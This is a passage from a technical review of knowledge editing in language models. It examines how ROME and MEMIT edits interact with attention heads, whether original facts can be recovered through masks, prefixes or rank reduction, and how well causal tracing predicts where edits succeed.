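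*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), published in November, still lists several relations of one subject among the field's unsolved problems.

### What is known about relation heads

No study appears to have measured relation heads before and after an edit. The Intel case concerns a mover head. Chughtai and colleagues studied only unedited models and left ROME to future work, and Cao and colleagues scored whole attention layers. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* comes closest. It tracked how strongly individual heads attend to the edited subject but did not sort the heads by role.

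Claims about relation heads in edited models are therefore inferred from the models' answers, and at least two explanations fit those answers. The relation heads may contribute as much as before while o\* outweighs them, or the edit may draw their attention to the subject and reduce their contribution.

In larger models, relation heads might even promote o\*. Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head in Pythia-6.9b that favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation words. When they stopped those words from attending to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. The relation words had evidently picked up information about the subject, and after an edit they could likewise pick up o\*.

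An ablation experiment could separate these possibilities:

1. Choose subjects for which the unedited model knows several facts, and relations for which relation heads matter (capitals, say, rather than nutrients). Label the heads in the unedited model and keep those labels after the edit.
2. Edit one fact per subject at several strengths. As a control, run edits that write the original object again.
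3. In both models, ask about the edited relation and one other. Cut the relation heads' direct connection to the output, which prevents later components from compensating. Repeat this with randomly chosen heads and with the final token's MLPs, because *Relation Also Knows* found that MLPs there add more relation-related information than attention does.
4. Measure the change in the gap between "German" and "Paris". The gap between "German" and "French" would reveal little, because relation heads raise all languages by similar amounts.

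If the relation heads still work normally, cutting them should narrow the lead of "German" over "Paris" on the language question about as much as it narrowed the lead of "French" before the edit. On the capital question, it should lower the score of "Paris" by a similar amount in both models. Smaller effects in the edited model would mean that the edit had weakened the heads. Measuring accuracy alone could miss this, because in the invented example with e at 8, "German" is the top answer to both questions whether or not the relation contributes anything.

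For questions that the edited model wrongly answers with o\*, researchers could then restore the relation heads' original outputs. If the model again gave "Paris" as the capital, the edit had changed what those heads contribute. If "German" remained the top answer and the edit had hardly changed the heads' outputs, the new object had outweighed them.

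## What happens to the original fact

An edit that makes a model give German as France's official language can leave the original fact in place. The edit may have overwritten the old fact, so that nothing in the model still leads from "France" to "French". But "French" may also get as much support as before and score lower than "German", or later layers may lower its score. The probability of "French" can't distinguish these cases. In the invented example above, adding 8 to the score of "German" cuts the probability of "French" from 94% to 0.7%, even though the score of "French" stays at 7.

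ROME overwrites the original fact at the edited layer. In the worked example, that layer's support for "French" fell from 2 to 0. But the replacement is complete only for the stored key, and ROME doesn't change the weights of any other layer. Several studies have since brought back the old answer, which shows that much of the original fact remains recoverable. They show less clearly what the edited model does with the old fact without such interventions.

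### Taking the update out of the weights

An edited matrix is the old matrix plus an update, so anyone who can identify the update can subtract it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did roughly this using only the edited weights. They wrote the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

in order of their singular values σ, from largest to smallest, and dropped the first few. ROME's rank-one update is so large in GPT-2 XL that the first component of the sum nearly matches it, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

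Across 310 ROME edits, dropping 11 components restored GPT-2 XL's original next token in 94.5% of cases. The best rates were 80% for GPT-J and LLaMA3-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B, where the first component resembles the update less closely.

The layers after the edit can evidently still turn the old value into the old answer. But the procedure first removes most of the edit, so its results are weak evidence about how the edited model normally runs. The original output also doesn't always state the fact in question. Unedited GPT-2 XL continued "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US" rather than a television network, and recovering that text counted as a success.

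Dropping whole components reverses every edit in the matrix at once. To reverse some edits and keep others, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, instead trained gates that shrink individual entries of the vectors u and v. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL still gave the edited answer for 74% of the edits they wanted to keep, compared with 21% when they dropped the leading components. Edits can therefore be partly separated, at least when there aren't too many.

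### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues looked for something that all edits have in common. They trained a mask K, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by K entry by entry keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The same mask had to work for every edit. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{KL} + \max(0,\, S - S_{max}) + \max\!\left(0,\; \delta - \log\frac{P(o \mid x)}{P(o^* \mid x)}\right)$$

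where P is the masked model's probability and x is the prompt. The KL term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the unedited model. S is the share of weights that the mask sets to zero, and the middle term penalises masks that exceed S_max, which was 10%. The last term pushes the old object o ahead of the new object o\*. With δ = 3, it disappears once o is about 20 times as likely as o\*.

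For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained each mask on 3,000 separate edits from ten CounterFact relations and tested it on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask for the last edited layer only, and tested it on another batch of 1,000. These are the results on the unseen edits:

| Method | Model | Weights masked in the layer | Old object ahead of new | Original top answer restored | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
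|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Without the mask, the old object was ahead for at most 2% of the ROME edits and 7% of the MEMIT edits.

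The ROME mask also worked on 1,000 edits from ten relations that were not in its training data. The old object came out ahead for 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA. This check matters because the 1,700 test edits had only 204 different old objects. Many of those probably occurred in training too, so a mask could have done fairly well just by making common answers more likely.

Another group repeated the result in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026). They trained such masks for five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3 8B. The masks restored the original top answer for 62% to 83% of unseen edits. Masks trained on one editing method and tested on others still restored it for 56% to 79%.

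However, a model can put the old object ahead without recalling it. The original objects in Holmov and colleagues' data had a low average probability in GPT-2 XL even before any edit, and in LLaMA the average was about 0.0025%, so for many of these facts there was little knowledge to bring back. Restoring the original top answer is a better test of whether the model has returned to its old behaviour, though that answer may not be the original fact.

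### What the mask takes away

The MEMIT results suggest that the masks do more than delete the edits. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT spreads its change over five layers and is designed so that the last one supplies a fifth of it. Masking 4.5% of the weights in that last layer still reversed 74% of the edits, so the mask probably counteracted much of what the other four layers contributed. If so, these reversals are weaker evidence that the old facts remain intact than simple deletion of the edits would be.

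A zero in the mask removes the whole weight, including the part that was there before the edit. In GPT-2 XL, masking a tenth of the edited matrix removes about a million weights, only 18% of which had received large updates from ROME. Holmov and colleagues report that the size of the update was 1.85 at the masked positions and 18.47 over the whole matrix. These figures look like matrix norms, which shrink when they cover fewer entries, so a random tenth of the matrix would give about 5.8. A typical masked weight had therefore probably changed about a third as much as the average weight.

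Holmov and colleagues also tried simpler ways to choose which weights to remove. They reversed over 90% of edits by zeroing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most. When they chose the largest edited weights instead, zeroing them worked far better than restoring their values from before the edit. If removing the update were all that mattered, restoring the old values should have worked at least as well. Restoring the old values of the weights under the trained mask would show how much of the mask's effect comes from removing the edit.

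Baser and colleagues also applied their masks to unedited models. In GPT-2 XL, the share of facts recalled fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which editing method they had used to train the mask, so the masks removed weights that GPT-2 XL needs for ordinary recall. The share fell less in GPT-J, from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9%, and hardly changed in Llama3. These results also rule out the possibility that the masks reverse edits by improving factual recall in general.

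Two of the three terms in the training loss reward restoring the original answer. A successful mask therefore shows that a suitable change to a small part of the layer can restore that answer for most facts, but not that the masked weights were the ones keeping the edits in place. The answer itself must come largely from the rest of the model, since one mask could hardly store the answers to facts it was never trained on.

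### Does the edit hijack attention?

Holmov and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that edits work by "hijacking" attention. In their account, the edited layer writes such a strong signal that later layers attend to it disproportionately, and the old fact stays in the model but never reaches the output.

After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP contributed 4.55 to the logit of the new object, compared with 0.13 to the logit of the old object before the edits. The mask removed this spike and substantially reduced the later attention contributions. In LLaMA, where the edited layer itself had changed only modestly, the mask removed the late attention peak and the accompanying rise in MLP contributions.

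A head can contribute more to a logit without attending more to the subject, because the value it reads there may be stronger. The experiments with an attention penalty also suggest that most edits don't need large shifts in attention.

The effect of the mask on attention isn't independent evidence either. Because the new object has to travel through attention, any change at the edited layer that stops the model from answering "German" will reduce attention's contribution to "German". If the model goes back to "French", attention's contributions should look much as they did before the edit. Subtracting ROME's update would have the same effect.

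To test whether edits need the masked weights, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME. Edit success fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They conclude that edits need the mechanism to succeed, but more than a third succeeded without it.

The drop may also be partly due to ROME's formula, which guarantees that the full matrix returns the new value for the subject's key. If a mask sets a tenth of the matrix to zero, the layer returns something different. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much this matters. Solving for ROME's update with the mask in place would be an even better test, because the update could then compensate for the missing weights.

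The experiments do support the more modest claim that edits to different facts have enough in common for one change to the edited layer to weaken most of them. The rest of the model can then often produce its old answer. This agrees with Friedman and Song's observation that some features appear after many unrelated edits. The common element could simply be an unusually strong value, which existing heads pass on with roughly their usual attention. The edit would then outweigh the old fact through the normal recall circuit.

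### Lost support or active suppression

In the comparison described earlier, Cao and colleagues also found that, after successful edits, both attention and MLPs in the middle layers contributed less to the old object's log-probability at the final token. They describe this as the two cooperating to suppress the original fact. Holmov and colleagues, by contrast, argue that MLPs after the edited layer still process the original fact and that the main change is in attention.

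Most of this apparent conflict arises because the two studies made different comparisons. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues found that MLP support for the new object ("German") after the edit was similar to MLP support for the old object ("French") before it. This is what one would expect if the edited fact uses the ordinary circuit, but it doesn't show that the MLPs still support "French" after the edit.

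Holmov and colleagues also tracked the old object after MEMIT edits. In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs in the edited layers contributed more to the old object's logit than before. Logits and log-probabilities can move in opposite directions, so this does not necessarily contradict Cao and colleagues' result, although it seems to do so more directly. In the invented example, a component that adds 1 to the logit of "French" and 6 to the logit of "German" lowers the probability of "French" from 94% to about 12%.

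Some of the suppression that Cao and colleagues attribute to attention may also be ordinary competition. Attention provides most of the support for the new object in the middle and late layers, and such support can by itself make the original object less likely. In the invented example, adding 8 to the score of "German" lowers the log-probability of "French" by 4.9, even though the score of "French" doesn't change.

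This explanation works less well for the MLPs in GPT-2 XL, because they added very little support for the new object. Their contribution to the old object must have fallen for another reason. Cao and colleagues report the difference between the edited and unedited models, so an MLP can have a negative score and still support the old object. For example, an MLP that used to add 2 to the log-probability of "French" and now adds 0.5 would score −1.5. The MLPs may have reinforced "French" when attention brought information about French to the final token, and stopped once attention brought information about German instead.

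So the two accounts' measurements can both be correct. After an edit, attention brings in a strong signal for the new object, and later MLPs respond to this changed input. Neither study shows that a component actively suppresses the old object.

A clearer test would subtract the logit of an answer unrelated to the edit, such as "Italian", from the logit of "French" at each layer of both models. Unlike the probability of "French", this difference does not depend on the logit of "German". If the difference stayed the same after the edit, "French" would have been outranked by "German" without being weakened relative to "Italian". A difference near zero would mean that "French" no longer scores higher than other languages, and a clearly negative one would point to active suppression.

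### Getting the old answer without changing the weights

Reading an edited model's internal vectors is a more direct way to test whether the model still has access to the old fact, which methods that alter the edited matrix can't show. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens on the intermediate layers of edited models such as GPT-J and found the supposedly deleted answer among 20 candidates in 38% of cases.

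Baser and colleagues trained a prefix of 16 vectors to make an edited model give its old answers. The prefix goes before the question, and the model's weights stay unchanged. The training loss rewarded the old object, penalised the new one and pulled the model's predictions towards those of the unedited model. They trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the original top answer for 80% of the test facts, compared with 49% for a prefix made of ordinary text tokens.

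The edit was still in the weights, but the prefix made it much less active. Words before the subject change the vector at the subject, which changes the key that the edited layer receives. If that key differs enough from the stored one, the layer may return something close to the old value. For MEMIT edits, Baser and colleagues measured the length of the vector that the update added at the subject's last token, summed over the edited layers. The prefix shortened it by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama3.

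The weaker update can't fully explain the recovery, because the update shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Baser and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the old answer through the layers. In the edited model, the old answer lost support in later layers. With the prefix, its support rose at about the same stage as in the unedited model and ended up higher.

A likely reason is that the prefix also helps models recall unedited facts. In unedited models, it raised the average share of facts recalled from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. The prefix may have taught the models to answer with a specific name instead of just continuing the sentence. Some of the recovery after edits could come from this general effect. Baser and colleagues say that their results don't establish a causal mechanism or show that the old knowledge is intact in any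 particular place.

Ordinary text can also make an edited model return to its old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* found later heads that still bring the old object to the final token, and tested their effect by zeroing the output of every head in which the logit lens gave the old object a probability above 10%. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits, this lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new answer from 16% to 21%. The probabilities shifted in the same directions in two Qwen2.5 models and with MEMIT, but the old answer remained more likely than the new one on average in every case, so these heads explain only part of the model's return to its old answer.

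It is also unclear where the heads got the old object. Every prompt in the experiment began with the object's name repeated several times, a Wikipedia summary of the object, or a question that stated the old fact, such as whether Joe Biden is the US president. At the subject's last token, the old object ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers, so the edit still seemed to hold there. The heads may have copied the old object from the start of the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. Repeating the ablation with prompts that bring back the old answer without mentioning it would help distinguish these two explanations.

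## Whether the circuit shows where to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle MLP layers because causal tracing identified those layers as important for recall. This choice assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption one fact at a time and found almost no support for it.

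### Causal tracing and edit success

Causal tracing is the experiment in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject and then restored one internal vector at a time. Let v be the normal vector at token t and layer ℓ. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring v recovers:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = \frac{p(o \mid s_{noise}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{noise}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{noise}, r)}$$

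Meng and colleagues chose their layer from averages over many facts, but individual facts can differ greatly from the average. In GPT-J, edits usually target roughly layers 4 to 9, but Hase and colleagues found many facts whose tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to install a false object, separately at each of nine layers between the first and the last. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of the edit, measured as the rise in the false object's probability divided by the largest rise possible. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects there were slightly harder to edit at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

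They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in edit success (R²) the choice of layer and the tracing effect could explain:

| Edit and measure | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited prompt | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, edited prompt, 74 facts that tracing places in few layers | 0.927 | 0.020 | 0.929 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
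| ROME, erasing the original object | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fine-tuning of five layers, noised subject | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The first row makes the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. An edit to the last MLP can hardly work when the prompt continues past the subject, because no later attention head can carry the new object to the final token. Much of the 94.7% is probably the gap between that layer and all the others. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

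Paraphrases are a fairer test because the layer explained only 28% of the variance in their case, which left plenty for tracing to explain. Tracing added about two percentage points.

The last row is the best result that Hase and colleagues could obtain for tracing. They designed that task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, by noising the subject and requiring the edit to make the model give the original answer anyway. Tracing still added only three points. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset and with a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero. These experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, but *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work found the same weak relationship in further models. That paper uses gradients to choose the layer instead.

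One reply is that tracing a single prompt is too noisy to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but errors of that size would weaken any correlation between tracing results and editing success, and would make tracing useless for choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

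Some recent methods still choose layers by tracing, with apparent success. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules such as mathematical formulas in GPT-J. The traced effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for worked instances of the same rules, so the method edits the two groups of layers separately. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edits Gemma3 with a trained editing network. Editing the traced layers scored 75.0 on a fine-grained generalization test, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers. Edit success was nearly the same, at 95.2 and 94.8. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, since edits there leave the model few later layers in which to use the new information. Comparing the traced layers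 with other middle layers would be a better test of tracing.

### Writing upstream of the heads that read

A simpler reply is that the structure of the residual stream explains the result. A head reads the sum of what earlier layers added at the subject's position, and nothing in this sum marks which layer supplied "French". If a mover head in layer 20 reads from the position of "France", an edit in layer 5, 10 or 15 can change what it reads, even if layer 7 supplied "French". The edited layer doesn't need to have held the old fact, since the new value can cancel "French" as well as add "German".

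Hase and colleagues similarly propose that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. The way ROME searches for an edit may resolve the puzzle. At whichever layer it edits, ROME searches for a new vector with all later layers in place, so the vector is fitted to the layers that will process it, whereas swapped layers have had no such adjustment.

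ROME edits worked even at layer 25 of GPT-J, which has only three of the model's 28 layers after it. As with the layer 18 edit to GPT-2 medium, an edit this late has to rely on whichever attention heads remain in the later layers. Success on the edited prompt is therefore poor evidence that an edit uses the ordinary recall circuit.

Side effects may be a better reason to prefer one layer over another. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model continue prompts like "France is a", then measured how much an edit raised the model's perplexity on those texts. Edits at later layers generally raised perplexity less, whereas the other measures mostly favoured earlier layers. Later edits may have smaller side effects because fewer attention heads read the vector they write.

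### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation for the mismatch, based on the multiple sets of layers they found in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To find a set, they gave the model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and replaced the subject's vectors in some layers with those for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the replaced layers. They used a greedy search that skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

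The second set was usually longer than the first and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one set also worked with the later part of the other. Tracing could easily mislead in such a model because it restores vectors in a damaged run, and so credits every route that can recover the answer, including routes the model may not normally use.

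Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it intervenes at a stage the subject's vector has to pass through, regardless of where the knowledge is stored. They did not test this by making edits, but one of their interventions supports part of it. Once the subject's vector was ready, they replaced it with another subject's vector in all later layers, and the model lost the right answer in over 99% of cases. So later layers still read the subject's position, even after the vector there needs no further processing.

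That result fits the upstream explanation better than the necessary-stage explanation. In LLaMA the subject was ready after about five layers on average, so most later layers are not a necessary stage for a typical fact. If edits to those layers succeed as they do in GPT-J, it is because heads have not yet read the subject's vector. Redundancy would then explain why tracing finds no single location for a fact, and edits would work without one because of the residual stream.

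### Editing inside and outside a circuit

A circuit might be a better guide to where to edit than tracing, because it picks out particular components or weights, whereas tracing ranks layers. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tried to edit GPT-2 inside and outside its circuits. They found each circuit by training a mask over the model's individual weights to keep a set that could still do a classification task. One task was to tell true statements of the form "A cat is a kind of animal" from false ones.

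They then edited 198 such facts, for instance making a British Shorthair a kind of dog, by fine-tuning either the circuit or its complement (the weights the mask had removed). With circuits that contained half of the weights, the two parts were the same size. The circuit was far harder to edit, although before editing it gave the true answers higher probability than the complement did. After editing, the median negative log-probability of the new answer was 7.78 in the circuit (a probability of about 0.04%) and 0.0126 in the complement (about 98.7%).

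Ge and colleagues compare this resistance to confirmation bias and suggest that it may indicate where the model stores knowledge. But a circuit for a grammar task, matching determiners to nouns, resisted the same edits, which makes it doubtful that the resistance is specific to the weights that hold these facts. Random halves of the model did not differ from their complements, so splitting the model in two doesn't by itself explain the gap. Some property of the weights a trained mask selects might explain it, such as how strongly their outputs respond to small changes.

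The experiment also differs from ordinary editing. While one side was being edited, all the other weights were set to zero, so editing "outside the circuit" meant editing a model with no circuit. The complement had less of an old answer to overcome, whereas an edit to a whole model has to compete with everything that still supports the original object. Even so, edits to the full model worked best. The experiment also fine-tuned many weights, while ROME updates one matrix to fit a chosen key and value. The study is therefore weak evidence about where to apply ROME, though it does show that how well part of a model recalls a fact doesn't determine how easily that part can be edited.

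### Circuits that shift during training

Even an accurate circuit describes the model only as it was before the change. Chen and colleagues, who found that attention edges change more than MLP edges during fine-tuning, also tested whether the original circuit shows which components to train. On arithmetic problems in Mistral-7B, they trained the 800 components that mattered most in the starting circuit and froze the rest. This worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random. A circuit from an already fine-tuned model was a better guide, which supports their view that the starting circuit had become outdated.

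Most of their tasks are not factual. The comparison of circuit-guided and random training used arithmetic, Boolean logic, pronoun gender, sentiment and resolving ambiguous references. Two tasks do involve recalling facts: FEVER, a fact-checking dataset from which they made sentences to complete, and zsRE, a set of questions about relations. They used these two to measure how far circuits move, and the circuits moved less than those for two tasks about patterns in the prompt:

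| Task | Change in attention components | Change in MLP components |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Induction (repeating a pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |

The figures are circuit distances in units of 10⁻⁵. A related task was to make the model forget biological knowledge from the WMDP-Bio dataset. The guided version forgot slightly more than the random one (73.6% against 71.6%) and kept slightly more of its other abilities (45.7% against 44.1%).

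Chen and colleagues conclude that localization seems to work for knowledge editing only because factual circuits happen to move slowly. Slow movement helps anyone who wants to edit facts, but a two-point advantage hardly shows that the circuit is a strong guide. Their objection also applies less directly to ROME, which keeps the model fixed while it searches for the new value and then changes one matrix in a single step. It applies more to long runs of edits, because each edit starts from a model that earlier ones have altered. Chen and colleagues included MEMIT in one comparison, but on arithmetic, so the result doesn't settle the question for facts.

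### The same site in masked diffusion models

If the usual edit site resulted only from how autoregressive models work, it should disappear in models that work differently. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on models that start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. In an autoregressive model, the subject's last token is the first position that can attend to the whole name, which makes it a natural place to collect information. Masked diffusion models don't have this constraint because they attend in both directions, so even the first token of "Eiffel Tower" can attend to the rest.

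Park and Jo compared the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, respectively. In all four models, they traced recall to the same site, the early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. LLaDA is the more convincing case because it was trained from scratch, whereas Dream began with Qwen's weights and might have inherited the site. The tracing peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even on facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

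Next they used an adapted version of MEMIT to edit 500 facts at once, varying the token position and layer of the edit. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, fairly well at its first, and much worse at positions after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and were strongest in the early and middle ones, which overlap with the tracing peak but don't match it exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

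Tracing, averaged over many facts, helps identify the token position and a rough range of layers to edit. Hase and colleagues agree, noting that ROME does better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. But tracing fails to identify the best layer, especially for a particular fact.

Edits at the same site can also behave differently. When the new object was several tokens long, edits to the diffusion models deteriorated much more sharply than edits to the autoregressive ones. Park and Jo traced the problem to the search for the new value, which used only fully masked answers, although the model also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the search restored much of the performance without moving the edit.

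### MLPs and attention as places to write

Attention heads also hold some factual knowledge, so in principle one could edit them instead of MLPs. *Through the Looking Glass* compared edits to MLPs and attention heads in a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small. Each edit was meant to make the model predict token B after token A, a simpler association than a fact, and changed either one MLP unit or one channel of an attention head. The comparison covered 1,176 trials with different token pairs, layers and edit strengths.

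At the weakest settings that worked, the results were:

| Site | Strength | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Held-out loss (3.173 unedited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP unit | 1 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 3.181 |
| Attention channel | 8 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1,142 | 3.501 |

An edit met a stricter criterion if it moved B into the top ten predictions after A, did not make B more likely elsewhere, and kept any increase in loss below 10%. Across all settings, 32% of MLP edits met this criterion, compared with 10% of attention edits. MLP edits avoid the dilution that weakens attention edits, which would be a practical reason to edit MLPs even if attention stored half of the model's facts.

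Depth also affected how well an added vector's direction was preserved. When a vector was added before layer 2, the resulting change at the end of the model had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with it. For vectors added before layer 11, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the direction. The effects of vectors added early also spread more to other positions. Late layers were therefore a better place to add vectors for these token pairs.

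Editing a fact about France requires the new information to move between tokens, which this experiment doesn't, because the model predicts B at token A's own position. "German" has to get from "France" to the end of the prompt, and an edit made in too late a layer leaves few attention heads to carry it. Early and middle layers may be a good compromise, because the model has already put the subject's name together by then and many of the heads that read it are in later layers. If so, the recall circuit does help to choose where to edit, by showing where those heads are.

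### What a successful edit shows about storage

For its MLP edits, *Through the Looking Glass* used spare units, which had the smallest activations over a large body of text and which the model barely used. The edits worked even though the model had shown no sign of associating A with B beforehand. If an edit can succeed in a unit that held nothing relevant, its success can't show that the old fact was stored there.

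Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, also conclude that changing a behaviour with a targeted edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes that behaviour. They edited internal representations instead of weights, and searched for the best possible edit at each location they compared. In their example, optimal edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model.

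A successful ROME edit shows that the key at the edited site distinguishes the subject well enough to trigger the change, at least in the prompts tested. It also shows that a path leads from that position to the output, and that the later layers can turn some vector there into o\*. The edit could succeed even if the site did not supply "French" beforehand, or was only one of several that did. The masks that restore old answers without changing other layers suggest that much of the original fact lies elsewhere.

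A failed edit is also inconclusive evidence of where a fact is stored. An edit to the last MLP fails because it has no path to the final token, regardless of what that MLP contains. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the circuits were hard to edit even though they recalled the facts better than their complements did.

Evidence that a site stores a fact would have to come from comparing edits at different sites. Hase and colleagues note that a single successful edit does not show whether success grows with the strength of the localization, whether the edit has to be at that site, or whether another site would work better. For ROME in GPT-J, success did not grow with the tracing effect, and edits worked at nearly every layer they tried.

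## Which uses of an edited fact succeed and which fail

A ROME or MEMIT edit takes effect only where the edited MLP receives an input close to the stored key. The new value then has to reach the final token early enough to affect the answer. The model should therefore recall an edited fact when a question is reworded, since the question still names the subject. Recall should be less reliable when the question uses another name for the subject, and should usually fail when the prompt doesn't name the subject.

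The results of Cao and colleagues follow this order. The study is from 2026, but its models, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, date from 2019 and 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest:

| Use of the edited fact | GPT-2 XL, ROME | GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | LLaMA2-7B, ROME | LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: same wording | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact: reworded | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
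| Popular: same wording | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Popular: alias of the subject | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Popular: chained question, edited fact first | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Popular: chained question, edited fact second | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In the earlier example of an edit to Prince's sibling, the alias test question is "Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson?" The edited fact is the first step in the chained question "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" It is the second step in "Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?", because the model must first identify the founder as Prince.

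Each chained test covers only 73 of the 120 edits. Cao and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, which may already have been unable to answer many of the chained questions. In-context editing did even worse on these questions, scoring 0.09 and 0.00 in GPT-2 XL, although it puts the new fact in the prompt. But it also scored only 0.01 on aliases, so the worked examples in its prompt may have taught the model to apply the new fact only to nearly identical questions.

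### Rewordings and aliases

Rewording can make an edit fail because the words before the subject affect the key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the subject's keys in GPT-J between the original and reworded versions of 500 edit prompts. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits made at later layers in this range were also less robust. In one set of 240 facts, the model gave the new answer to 92.5% of reworded questions after a ROME edit at layer 5, but to only 31.7% after an edit at layer 20.

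In a test on 100 CounterFact edits, the new object outranked the old one after edits at layer 20 for 94% of the original prompts, but for only 73% of the paraphrases. After edits at layer 5, the figures were 100% and 99.5%. Late edits leave fewer attention heads to carry the new object, which could explain the drop on paraphrases without any change in the keys. However, the high success rate on the original prompts suggests that this is not the main cause.

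An alias changes the subject's tokens, but the edit should still work if the early layers turn both names into similar vectors before the edited MLP. This seems to happen fairly often, since alias scores in LLaMA2-7B were roughly three quarters to four fifths of the scores for the original wording. However, some aliases are easier because they contain the original name. "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", so the edit may act at that word even if the early layers don't turn the full name into a similar vector.

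### Synonyms and reversed statements

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested ROME on synonyms and reversed statements in two older models, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. They report that the edits worked on at least 96% of the original prompts but scored much lower on the synonyms and reversed statements.

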